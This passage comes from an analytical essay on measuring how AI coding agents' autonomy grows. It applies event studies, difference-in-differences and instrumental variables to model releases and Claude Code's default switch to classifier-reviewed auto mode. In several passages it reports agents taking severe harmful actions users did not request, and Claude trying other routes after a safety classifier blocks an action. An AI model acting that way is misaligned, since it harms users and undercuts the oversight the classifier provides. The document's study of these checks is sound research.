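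Single updates could have large effects. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, released a day apart, token use rose by 52% and the average number of tool calls went from 7.3 to 10.6, while the share of problems solved stayed at 26%. The update had rewritten the search tools and changed how the agent presented their results to the model. An analyst watching actions per prompt would have seen a 45% rise in one day, even though the model and tasks were the same and there were no users whose trust could have changed. Across all the runs, the agent made more tool calls on problems it failed to solve (about 13) than on those it solved (about 7).

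The study covers one harness and one model, and the model is weaker than the leading commercial ones. With 100 runs per version, the solve rate can change by several percentage points by chance alone, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. The increase in token use is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

A company could also run the old and new models on the same set of past tasks in one fixed harness. With no users involved, any difference in results would come from the models, so this would measure the capability gain directly. The event study would then show how much of that gain users took up.

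### When everyone gets the new model at once

Many releases leave no comparison group, because every user gets the new model on the same day. The best solution would be to keep a random group of users on the old model for a while, but companies are often unwilling to withhold a better product or to maintain two versions.

Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes another way to use such releases. A new model may improve a lot at coding but only a little at creative writing, so people who mostly write code experience a larger improvement than people who mostly write fiction. The method compares users by how much their mix of tasks before the release exposes them to the model's improvements.

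Each user's exposure in a given week is a weighted average:

Q_it = Σ_c (w_ic × q_cv)

Here w_ic is the share of user i's earlier work that falls into category c, and q_cv is version v's quality score in that category, where v is the version in use in week t. The method then subtracts the average exposure of everyone on the same version from each user's exposure. It also includes a separate control for each version, which absorbs publicity, seasonal demand and anything else that affects all users of that version equally.

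The shares come from before the upgrade and stay fixed afterwards. If they could change, a user who took up coding because the new model was good at it would seem to have been more exposed from the start, and an effect of the upgrade would be mistaken for exposure to it.

Tribbia tested the method on artificial data for 100,000 users over 26 weeks, with three model versions and a known effect of quality on whether people used the product. The method recovered 81% to 88% of that effect, depending on the fitting procedure. It missed the rest because a few weeks of use are only a rough guide to someone's usual tasks. It recovered 78.5% with three weeks of earlier data and 86.7% with seven. The table compares the method with others on the same data.

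| Method | Share of the true effect recovered |
|---|---:|
| Frozen task mix with version controls | 87% |
| Changes within each user (difference-in-differences) | 78% |
| A separate baseline for each user | 69% |
| No version controls | 63% |
| Current task mix instead of the earlier one | 62% |

Dividing the estimate by a measure of the stability of people's task mixes raised the recovery to 102%. The same correction made the results worse for other outcomes. For session length, it raised the recovery from 99% to about 115%. Session length is the outcome closest to turn length, so analysts studying autonomy shouldn't apply the correction automatically.

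Recovering a known effect from artificial data shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The main assumption is that users' task mix is unrelated to anything else that changes their behaviour, after controlling for their characteristics and earlier activity. Tribbia acknowledges that this assumption would fail if software engineers' engagement were already growing faster than creative writers' for some other reason.

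With agents, the users most exposed to a new model may well also be the most exposed to other changes. Suppose a company releases a model that is better at coding and improves its harness's code-editing tools on the same day. Programmers are then the most exposed to both, and controlling for the version can't separate the two effects. The same problem arises if programmers are becoming more permissive faster than other users.

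Applying the formula to autonomy raises a further problem, because the formula uses the level of quality each user experiences, not the improvement. In Tribbia's artificial data, the coding score rises from 3.50 to 4.41 and the creative writing score from 2.79 to 3.77. These gains are almost equal, so a programmer has a higher exposure than a novelist both before and after the upgrade, and much of the estimate depends on that persistent difference. Programming may also take more actions than writing, whatever the model. The method would attribute this difference in actions to quality unless the controls for earlier behaviour remove it.

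It is therefore safer to relate the change in each user's autonomy to the change in their exposure. Suppose a new model's score rises by 0.8 for coding and by 0.2 for writing. Exposure then rises by 0.68 for someone whose earlier work was 80% coding and 20% writing, and by 0.32 for someone with the opposite mix. If actions per prompt rise by 20% in the first group and 11% in the second, the extra 0.36 of exposure goes with an extra 9 points of growth, or 25 points per unit of exposure. The model then accounts for 17 of the first group's 20 points and 8 of the second group's 11. The remaining 3 points in each group come from causes that affected everyone, such as publicity or a general rise in permissiveness.

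This split assumes that a unit of quality has the same effect in both kinds of work. Methods based on changes also recovered less of the true effect in Tribbia's tests, which Tribbia attributes to fitting straight-line models to an outcome limited to zero to seven days a week. Actions per prompt has no such upper limit, so the loss may be smaller. A placebo test is worthwhile here too. If users with more exposure to the June upgrade were already increasing their use of agents faster in April, the upgrade can't explain that faster growth.

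### Faults, rumours and pauses

A fault that temporarily makes a model worse can be more informative than an upgrade, because companies don't advertise it and it usually ends on a known date. Suppose a fault lowers actions per prompt from 12 to 9. After the company fixes it, the figure rises to 10.5 within a day, then takes another month to return to 12. The fix restores the model's full capability immediately, so the first rise reflects capability and the slower one probably reflects users regaining trust. This interpretation requires following the same accounts, since some users may have left. If the fault affected only some servers or regions, users elsewhere can serve as a comparison group.

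The dates of model changes should come from the company's engineering records, because complaints are an unreliable guide. In *Opus 4.5 nerfed?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user found the model suddenly terse and prone to errors but admitted having no concrete evidence. Someone replied that there were no confirmed changes to the model. If such a rumour spreads while the model is unchanged, any resulting fall in autonomy comes from users' attitudes, so the rumour provides a rare test of permissiveness alone.

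People can also blame the model for a fault in the harness. During the complaints about limits in January 2026, some developers thought a recent version of Claude Code was wasting tokens. Techzine reports that going back to an older version helped some of them, although others disagreed, and Anthropic hadn't found a structural error. An analyst can learn from developers who go back to an older version but keep the same model, because the harness is the main thing that changes.

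A long gap between releases is another test. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. During the pause, new frontier models can't be the cause of any growth in agent autonomy among people who already use Anthropic's latest one.

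Growth may continue for a while as users adjust to that model, but it should slow. If the model justifies turns 30% longer and users close a fifth of the remaining gap each week, the thirteenth week after its release adds only 0.4 percentage points. Steady growth of 4% a week three months into the pause would be hard to explain by slow take-up. It would point to the harness, users' skill, their tasks or their permissiveness, and support Anthropic's view that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If growth faded instead, new models had probably been causing much of it.

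Other things can change during the pause. Anthropic can keep updating Claude Code, so the analyst would need to compare users on the same version. Competitors can keep releasing models, and the users who most want to delegate long tasks may be the first to leave for them. Their departure would shorten Claude Code's longest turns even if the remaining users behaved as before. Tracking only the accounts that stay would remove this effect from the trend, but the result would describe only users who were content to wait.

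## Changes in permission settings as natural experiments

Unlike a model release, a change in permission settings keeps the model the same but lets it do more before it has to ask a person. If autonomy then rises among people who keep using that model, the rise can't be due to a better model.

The clearest case so far is Claude Code's switch to auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August 2026. Enterprise and API customers still started in Manual mode unless they chose otherwise. No one appears to have published a before-and-after comparison, but an analyst with the logs could make one.

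### What changed, and for whom

The switch didn't change the default for everyone on the three plans. People who had set their own default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to change, and defaults set by an organisation's administrators stayed in place.

Anthropic made other changes to auto mode around the same time. The table draws on the announcement, Anthropic's release notes (2026), Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) and Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*.

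| Date or version | Change | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Early June 2026 | Customers can turn on auto mode through a configuration setting | Users of Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry |
| Version 2.1.207 (July) | Auto mode no longer needs that setting; Opus 4.8 becomes the default model | Users of cloud providers |
| 7 August | The classifier's checks become free | Pro, Max and Team |
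| 14 August | New sessions start in auto mode | Pro, Max and Team |
| Version 2.1.247 | Prompts to approve a shell command also offer a switch to auto mode | People in Manual mode who have access to auto mode |
| Version 2.1.283 | New terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode | All other plans and providers |
| Late October (planned) | New sessions in most Claude apps start in auto mode | Pro, Max and Team |

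Anthropic had planned to extend the default to its remaining customers within about a month. Classmethod covered version 2.1.207 on 11 July, and *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) dates version 2.1.330 to 20 November. If releases came at an even pace, version 2.1.283 appeared around the start of October, so the two groups of customers had different defaults for about seven weeks. Anyone who put off updating kept the old default for longer, so analysts need the version each session ran as well as its date.

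### Difference-in-differences

Suppose Team customers' agents do more per prompt after 14 August. Enterprise customers, whose default hadn't changed yet, show roughly how much of that growth would have happened anyway. Users who stay on an old model after a release provide the same kind of comparison. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts the change in one group, here Enterprise, from the change in the other.

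Team and Enterprise are sensible to compare because both serve organisations. Customers of cloud providers are best left out because their default model changed in July. Anthropic's staff aren't useful either, because almost all of them already used auto mode, as two members of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026). As with a model release, the analyst should follow accounts that were active in both periods, on the same model and with a similar mix of tasks.

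The period before the switch could run from 10 July to 6 August, and the period after it from 14 August to 10 September. These dates leave out the week between the announcement and the switch, when the checks were already free and some people may have changed mode early.

Actions per typed prompt is a suitable outcome. A measure that counts each approval as a human input would jump on 14 August because the approvals had gone, even if people and agents otherwise behaved the same. The analyst also needs the share of sessions that start in auto mode, to confirm that the new default took effect, and a measure of burden that doesn't depend on users noticing mistakes.

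The figures below are invented.

| Actions per typed prompt | 10 July to 6 August | 14 August to 10 September | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Team (new default) | 10.0 | 13.2 | +32% |
| Enterprise (old default) | 14.0 | 15.4 | +10% |

Without the switch, Team accounts would presumably also have grown by 10%, to 11.0 actions. They reached 13.2, so the estimated effect is

1.32 ÷ 1.10 = 1.20, or a 20% rise.

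Subtracting the changes in actions gives 3.2 − 1.4 = 1.8 extra actions instead of 2.2, because the groups started at different levels. Percentages are probably better for groups that start so far apart, and the analyst should choose the method before looking at the results.

The estimate depends on parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have grown at the same rate if the default hadn't changed. Nobody can observe that directly, but the analyst can check whether they grew at the same rate before the change. Suppose Team accounts had been gaining on Enterprise accounts by 1% a week since May. The midpoints of the two periods are five weeks apart, so a gain of about 5% would have come anyway, and the estimate falls from 20% to 14%. Testing a placebo date in June would also help catch such a trend.

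Developers at one company share projects, settings and deadlines, so the margin of error should be based on the number of companies, not the number of prompts.

### Who follows a default

The 20% rise is an average over all Team accounts, including many that the switch did not affect. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, writes that he had moved all his work to auto mode in June, so the new default changed nothing for him. If the switch moved half of all Team prompts from Manual to auto mode and had no effect on the rest, a 20% average rise would mean a 40% rise for the prompts that moved.

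That 40% figure applies to people who keep the product's default mode. They may be newer to the product, or do work in which mistakes do little harm. Developers who had deliberately chosen Manual mode might respond quite differently to being moved to auto mode, and this comparison doesn't measure their response.

Switching to auto mode left some users with less latitude. In a quarter of interactive sessions, the user starts Claude Code in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Users who accept the offer to switch from that mode to auto mode get more checks. Auto mode also sets aside a user's broadest standing permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, and sends the commands they covered to the classifier. Grouping accounts by their July settings would separate these users from those who had been answering every prompt.

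None of this requires a change in trust. If an office sets its printers to print on both sides, paper use falls even if nobody cares more about saving paper. Vonk similarly points out that auto mode now reaches people who never thought about it. Claude Code shows a message the first time it starts in the new mode, but Ganglani thought that almost nobody had noticed the later extension to all plans.

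Users who keep the new default look more permissive in the logs, but the change comes from Anthropic's decision. The jump in autonomy is still useful, because measuring how burden changes when the same model does more would help estimate the slope of the supply curve. It is a poor basis for a forecast, though, since a default can change from Manual to auto only once.

A default can still affect trust. Some users will take it as a recommendation, and Anthropic published its safety results with the announcement. Others may come to trust auto mode after a few weeks without trouble. A jump in a user's first session under the new default is mostly due to the default, while growth over the following weeks could reflect trust gained through experience. It would also help to know how many people went back to Manual mode, which takes one keystroke, and whether they did so after a mistake.

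### What else changed with the default

Auto mode also changes the harness. It encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which would lengthen turns even if the approval prompts had stayed. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude often tries another route, which adds actions. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Each separate check also takes time, so a turn can last longer without containing more work.

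One way to detect the nudge to act independently is to look at requests that rarely needed approval, such as asking Claude to explain code. If actions per prompt rise by 8% for those requests and by 25% for requests to change code, the removal of approval prompts can't explain most of the 8%. Anthropic could go further with a randomised test, because Claude Code has a separate "Proactive" setting that encourages the agent to act independently but keeps the approval prompts.

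According to Anthropic, the classifier's work counted towards subscribers' usage limits until 7 August, a week before the default changed. Ending this left more of each allowance for the agent. People who were already using auto mode in July got the extra allowance but no new default. If their actions per prompt hardly changed, the extra allowance probably had little effect.

The Enterprise group is also an imperfect control for the switch. Administrators could make auto mode the default for their own companies at any time, and version 2.1.247 began offering it inside approval prompts. Both would make the estimated effect too small. Other differences between the plans could bias the estimate in either direction. For example, Enterprise customers may have stricter rules about what an agent can access, or a different pattern of August holidays.

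Seven weeks is long enough to see an immediate effect but may be too short to see changes in what people delegate. If developers respond to a new default as slowly as Cursor's users did to better models, the comparison would miss most of those changes.

Some smaller comparisons avoid the differences between plans. The new default required version 2.1.228 on a Mac but version 2.1.233 on Windows. Among Team users still on versions 2.1.228 to 2.1.232 after 14 August, Mac users therefore started in auto mode and Windows users in Manual mode, though the harness was otherwise much the same. There were probably few such users, and they were slow to update, but comparing them could confirm or contradict the main result. Older models such as Opus 4.5 don't support auto mode, so people who kept using them on the same plans are another comparison group.

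Anthropic can also turn auto mode off temporarily from its own servers. Affected sessions use Manual mode until they end, even if the user would prefer auto mode. The same person may therefore work in both modes within a week, on the same model, for reasons unrelated to trust. The analyst would have to check that the outage didn't also slow down the agent.

Researchers can repeat the analysis with the later extensions. If the new default caused a 20% rise among Team accounts, Enterprise accounts should show a similar rise once they update to version 2.1.283. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode and could serve as the comparison group, though their work may be unusual. The planned October change to other Claude apps could show whether the effect also appears outside programming.

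### Approvals as a measure of trust

Anthropic justified the switch partly by arguing that approving had become a habit. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported an approval rate of 93%, so the share of refusals seems to have more than halved within months. Growing trust, growing fatigue, or a model that proposes fewer bad commands could explain the drop.

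A 97% approval rate isn't in itself evidence of carelessness, because if 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a fully attentive user approves 99% of them. The contrast with plans is also weaker than it looks, because rejecting a plan is the normal way to tell Claude what to change in it, and a job with a single plan can involve many commands. If each command has an independent 3% chance of refusal, a job with 16 permission prompts has a 39% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.97^16), the same as the rejection rate for plans.

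A controlled study offers better evidence, because every participant faced a command that should have been refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

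Testers also became less vigilant over a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like fatigue, although people who click through prompts quickly may also reach the fiftieth sooner. Choosing the timing of the dangerous prompt at random would rule out this second explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her own work. Even so, most of the testers approved something that nobody should have trusted. An approval in the logs is therefore weak evidence of trust, and removing approval prompts may greatly reduce recorded human involvement while barely reducing people's actual control over the agent.

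The study also suggests a problem for the sign test. If auto mode catches far more dangerous commands than users do, autonomy could rise and burden could fall on the same day. That combination normally indicates capability growth, but here the classifier would cause it, and the model would be unchanged.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users still chose their own mode then, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm was in either mode.

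Standing permissions are a better sign of permissiveness than approvals, because creating one takes a deliberate step. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python code. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, though it isn't clear whether the share counts all such rules or only the broad ones.

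These people chose to give the agent more autonomy before the default changed. They may have trusted it more or been tired of clicking. This growth is a reason to check the parallel-trends assumption carefully. If Team users were adding such rules faster than Enterprise users, the agent's autonomy would have grown faster on Team even in Manual mode.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in all of these results. Auto mode makes it more practical to leave the company's models running for hours, and Anthropic used the announcement to defend a decision it had already made. Anthropic also ran or commissioned the studies. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a moderate bias in the tester study to reverse, but the exact figures need independent replication. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

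### Higher output among adopters

The announcement also reports that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests, without explaining how Anthropic made the comparison. Selection alone could produce this difference. Suppose developers who adopt auto mode go from 10 pull requests a month to 11, while those who stay in Manual mode go from 8 to 8.8. The adopters ship 25% more both before and after the switch, and both groups grow by 10%, so auto mode has no effect in this example.

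Companies that change the setting for everyone at once would provide a better test. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, so the switch wasn't limited to those keenest to try it. But the company chose when to switch, so an analyst would want to compare it with similar companies that switched later.

An earlier study of Cursor, *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025), comes closer to a natural experiment. It is by Suproteem Sarkar, the economist who later worked with Cursor on task complexity. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes its difference-in-differences analysis of 24 organisations with access to Cursor and eight without. After Cursor's agent became the default way to generate code, the organisations with access merged 39% more code changes a week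 than the comparison predicted. The share that developers later reverted didn't change significantly over the next six months.

LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) instead describes the 39% as the gap between companies that use the agent as their default and companies that don't. If so, the companies chose the default themselves, and ambitious companies might be more likely to choose it. In both accounts, however, the eight comparison organisations weren't using Cursor at all, and the change of default seems only to set the study's starting date. The 39% could therefore include the effects of better models and improvements to the agent as well as the effect of the default.

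With only eight comparison organisations, one unusual company can change the result substantially. If its merges fell by 40% because of a reorganisation, the group's average growth would drop by five percentage points, and Cursor's apparent effect would rise by the same amount. The number of merged changes also measures output, which can rise because developers write more code themselves or give the agent more small jobs, even if the agent hasn't become more autonomous.

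A stronger test would compare Cursor's customers with one another. The new default could change the habits of 90% of developers at a company where 10% had already chosen the agent, but only 20% at a company where 80% had. If merges rose equally at both, the default probably wasn't the cause.

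## Estimating the split with instrumental variables

A comparison around a model release or a new default estimates the effect of that one event. Splitting a rise that built up over several months is harder, because capability and permissiveness may both have been changing throughout. To do this with the supply and demand model, an analyst needs to know how fast burden rises with autonomy (the slope a) and how strongly users respond to burden (the slope b). The logs don't show either slope directly, and economists usually estimate such slopes with instruments.

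### What makes an instrument valid

An instrument has to meet three conditions, which the lottery for swimming lessons can illustrate. Relevance means that the instrument changes the cause, so the lottery is useless if no winner takes up the free place. Exclusion means that the instrument affects the outcome only through the cause, so the winners mustn't also get a free gym pass. Independence means that the instrument is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, as it would be if the winners were drawn at random. The lottery fails this condition if the organisers give sporty children extra tickets.

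If all three hold, a simple ratio gives the effect of the cause:

effect of the cause = (instrument's effect on the outcome) ÷ (instrument's effect on the cause)

If winning raises average fitness by 3 points and the share of children taking lessons by 60 percentage points, the effect of lessons is 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points. Economists call this the Wald estimator.

People's use of AI is rarely random. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, explains that economists assume from the start that people choose their own treatment, so those who get it already differed from those who don't. An experiment can introduce randomness. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, used random access to an AI assistant as an instrument for using it, because workers with access didn't necessarily use the assistant.

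*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses the timing of firms' scheduled contract reviews as an instrument, without running an experiment. The study covers 5,414 firms that already managed their code on GitHub and could buy its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, from January 2023. Large firms need legal, security and budget approval to buy new software, which is easier to get during a scheduled contract review because the right people are already meeting. A firm due for review in March could therefore adopt Copilot early more easily than one due in November. Because the review dates were set before Copilot went on sale, this difference probably had little to do with the firms' hiring plans.

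A year after their review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still awaiting review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical staff a month. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the extra adopters must account for the entire hiring difference, so the effect on those firms must be much larger than 7.6%. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption reduced their quarterly technical hiring by 29%.

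They also looked for signs that the exclusion restriction had failed. For example, reviews might coincide with budget cuts, which would reduce hiring whether or not a firm used Copilot. But reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after the launch had no effect on the hiring of non-technical professionals such as accountants. A simple comparison of adopters with other firms would have been useless. After late 2022, adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to other firms', while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%, because they had been hiring much faster beforehand.

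### Why a release reveals the demand slope

In the supply and demand model, autonomy and burden are

A = (t + bc) ÷ (1 + ab)

p = (at − c) ÷ (1 + ab)

Suppose a release raises capability, c, and leaves permissiveness, t, alone. Then A changes by b ÷ (1 + ab) for each unit of c, and p changes by −1 ÷ (1 + ab). Dividing one by the other gives

change in A ÷ change in p = −b

A release shifts supply by improving the model, but users' rule for delegating stays the same. The points before and after the release therefore both lie on the demand curve, and we can use them to estimate its slope. The same logic lets economists estimate demand for a crop from the price changes that follow good and bad harvests.

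A change in permission settings does the reverse. If t rises and c stays the same, A changes by 1 ÷ (1 + ab) for each unit of t and p by a ÷ (1 + ab), so

change in p ÷ change in A = a

The change shifts demand while the agent stays the same, so we can estimate the slope of supply from how much more trouble the agent causes when it has more freedom.

For example, suppose log autonomy rises by 0.20 after a release and burden falls by 0.25 corrections per ten actions. Then b is 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8. If a new default also raises log autonomy by 0.20 but raises burden by 0.10, a is 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5. These numbers are invented because no one appears to have published estimates of either slope for a real agent.

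### The split in numbers

With both slopes, the analyst can divide up a rise in autonomy. Anthropic's longest turns grew from about 25 minutes to 45, which in logarithms is a rise of ln(45 ÷ 25) = 0.588. Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy, but it will do for an illustration. Suppose that burden fell by 0.10 over the same period, from 1.0 to 0.9 corrections per ten actions. The two original equations then show how far each curve shifted:

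c = aA − p = (0.5 × 0.588) + 0.10 = 0.394

t = A + bp = 0.588 − (0.8 × 0.10) = 0.508

Since 1 + ab is 1.4, the contributions to the rise are

capability: bc ÷ 1.4 = (0.8 × 0.394) ÷ 1.4 = 0.225, or 38%

permissiveness: t ÷ 1.4 = 0.508 ÷ 1.4 = 0.363, or 62%

The effects of capability and permissiveness add up to the whole rise in logarithms, but not in minutes. Capability alone would have taken the longest turns from 25 minutes to about 31, and permissiveness alone would have taken them to about 36. Those increases explain 17 of the 20 extra minutes, and the other three come from the two percentage increases compounding.

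Suppose instead that burden fell by 0.40. Then c is 0.694 and t is 0.268, so capability accounts for 67% of the rise and permissiveness for 33%. Because the logs miss mistakes that nobody notices, recorded corrections might fall by 0.40 while an audit of the same users finds that burden fell by only 0.10. An analyst who relied on the logs would attribute two-thirds of the rise to capability, when the audit supports little more than a third.

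The slopes matter just as much. A single formula gives permissiveness's share for any values:

share = (1 + bp ÷ A) ÷ (1 + ab)

The table shows what happens when each slope is half or double its original value.

| a | b | Permissiveness's share if burden falls by 0.10 | Share if burden falls by 0.40 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 85% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 52% | −6% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 62% | 33% |
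| 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 28% | −3% |

A negative share means that users became less permissive and that capability alone would have produced a larger rise than the one observed. With slopes this uncertain, the data are consistent with almost any split, so the reliability of the estimate depends on the quality of the instruments.

### Candidate instruments

Few events change only capability or only permissiveness. Suppose the release in the earlier example also brought publicity that raised t by 0.07. Autonomy would then rise by 0.25 instead of 0.20, burden would fall by 0.225, and the ratio would give an estimate of 1.11 for b instead of 0.8. Now suppose the new default came with a safety classifier that lowered burden by 0.07 at every level of autonomy. Autonomy would rise by 0.24 and burden by only 0.05, so the estimate of a would be 0.21 instead of 0.5. Small violations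 of exclusion can therefore change the estimated slopes a great deal.

The table covers the most plausible candidates.

| Candidate | What it moves | How exclusion can fail | Who could get the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release timing | Capability, so it reveals b | Publicity, new limits or a harness update arrive at the same time | The agent's developer; customers who export their logs |
| Exposure to an upgrade | Capability, more for some kinds of work than others; reveals b | The most exposed users were already changing faster, or also got better tools | The developer, which can classify earlier tasks |
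| Default changes | Permissiveness as exercised, so it reveals a | The new mode also changes the agent's instructions or catches more mistakes | The developer; large customers that set their own defaults |
| Prices and usage limits | How much users can delegate at a given burden; reveals a | Users switch models or choose different jobs; limits change along with a release | The developer; for prices, anyone with marketplace data |
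| Outages | Capability, if users fall back on a weaker model; permissiveness, if only automatic approval stops working | Users postpone difficult work; the service is also slow | Anyone, for dates on public status pages; the developer, for usage |
| Regional availability | Access to a model, so it can reveal b | Prices, laws and holidays also differ; users find a way round the restriction | The developer; outsiders, for public code |
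| Contract review dates | When an organisation gets an upgrade; can reveal b | The same meeting changes limits and permissions | The developer or a reseller with sales records |

A study of releases can use a short window to reduce the chance of including unrelated events. For this reason, *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026), which treats changes in the cost and quality of language models as supply shocks, looks only at the seven days before and after each one. Seven days would be too short for agents if developers respond as slowly as Cursor's study suggests.

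A quiet window may not exist anyway. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked the revenue shares of models on the marketplace OpenRouter in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Each of the four leading models they examined most closely faced a new rival of comparable or greater capability more than once every two weeks. An existing model's share fell by an average of 0.26 log points in the four weeks after such a release, and by 0.24 in the rare four-week windows without one.

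An instrument based on each user's exposure to an upgrade doesn't rely on the upgrade's date alone. Tribbia's method measures exposure from users' earlier tasks. Similarly, *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) predicts each household's exposure to ChatGPT from the sites its members visited in 2021, then uses that prediction as an instrument for whether they ever used ChatGPT. It estimates that use raised total browsing time between 2022 and 2024 by 1.243 log points, or a factor of about 3.5. An effect that large raises the question of whether the exposed households' browsing would have grown faster even without ChatGPT.

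Outages are closer to random, but longer agent turns run into more of them. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used ChatGPT outages as an instrument for students' reliance on it. The study measured exposure as the seconds of outage between a student's first and last attempts at a question, and controlled for the time taken because slower students run into more outages. With agents, a three-hour turn is far more likely to overlap an outage than a one-minute turn, so the same measure would make outages appear to lengthen turns. It is safer to define exposure by whether the service was down when the user sent the request, though the estimate would still be biased if users put off their hardest jobs until the service recovered.

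Regional restrictions can change access overnight. Italy's ban on ChatGPT began on Friday 31 March 2023, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compares the four working days before the ban with the four starting the following Monday. The study also examines how users adapted, which matters because users who connect through another country's network appear in the logs as foreign, making the ban look more effective than it was.

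Usage limits pose a different problem because they hide what users would have done. If a limit stops a turn after 20 minutes, the log records 20 minutes even if the agent would have worked for an hour. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) makes the same point about caps on the length of a model's output. It suggests randomising the caps, or using a statistical model that treats a capped length as a minimum. It also argues that at least one randomised phase is necessary to learn how prices affect demand, because past logs are usually not enough when companies set prices according to what they thought users would pay.

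The company that runs the agent could do this without raising anyone's price. It could estimate a by giving a random tenth of its users a higher limit for a month, and b by releasing a new model to another random tenth a month early. Early access would still make some users more enthusiastic, but random assignment is much easier to defend than any event in the table.

### Weak instruments

The ratio becomes unreliable when the instrument barely changes the cause, because the analyst is dividing by a number close to zero. Suppose a new default raises autonomy by only 0.02 and burden by 0.01, so the true slope is 0.5. If chance errors shift the measured change in autonomy to 0.005, the estimated slope becomes 2, and if they shift it to −0.01, the estimate becomes −1.

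Analysts measure an instrument's strength with the F-statistic. With a single instrument, they calculate it by dividing the instrument's effect on the cause by the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) and squaring the result. An effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.04 gives an F of 25. A common rule of thumb is that F should be above 10. Raymond and Dillon use a stricter threshold of 23.1, and the F for their contract reviews is 30.7.

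When a release is the instrument, the causal variable is burden, because b measures how users respond to burden. A release that doubles autonomy but hardly changes burden is therefore a weak instrument. This will often happen with users like the developer who always accepts redoing one job in ten.

A high F-statistic doesn't show that an instrument is valid. To estimate how price affects demand for a model, Zhang and colleagues tried using DeepSeek's launch of two very cheap models in early 2025 as a shock to competitors' relative prices. The F-statistic was 103. But when they repeated the calculation for every eight-week window in their data, all 26 gave an F above 10. Competitors' prices had barely moved, so the instrument was mostly picking up existing differences between expensive and cheap models. Once they allowed for trends linked to those differences, F fell to 3.3.

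A large number of sessions can also give false confidence. Ten million sessions around one release can measure very precisely what changed that month, but they all share the same publicity, harness update and rival launches, so for estimating the effect of better models, the release is closer to one observation than to ten million.

Suppose an analyst estimates b separately from each of a dozen releases. The estimates average 0.8, but other events that coincide with the releases make them vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for b then runs from about 0.48 to 1.12. Ten times as many sessions would hardly narrow it, because the variation comes from the releases. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many releases, and by then users might respond differently. Using exposure to an upgrade lets the analyst also compare kinds of work, but everyone who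 mainly writes code still shares the same change in coding ability. Contract reviews are a useful instrument partly because thousands of firms reach theirs in different months.

### Effects on those who respond

Like the swimming lottery, any instrument shows the cause's effect only on the people whose behaviour the instrument changes, whom economists call compliers. *Labour by Design* (2022), a review of work by the economists David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, gives the example of the US draft lottery during the Vietnam War, which Angrist used to estimate how military service affected men's later earnings. Most of those who served were volunteers who would have gone whatever their lottery number, so the lottery can't show how service affected them.

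When a new default is the instrument, the compliers are people who keep defaults, and many of the longest turns may well come from other users. A model release identifies the demand slope mainly for people who try new models early. A formula that uses both slopes therefore combines the behaviour of inattentive users with that of keen ones, and its result describes users in general only if the two groups have similar slopes. An analyst can partly check this by estimating each slope separately for light and heavy users.

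The ratio also relies on a fourth condition, monotonicity: the instrument must not push different people in opposite directions. The switch to auto mode may violate it, because it added checks for some users who had been bypassing them. These users count negatively in the average. *Labour by Design* notes that this matters little if there are few of them, so leaving out accounts that bypassed checks before the switch would be sensible.

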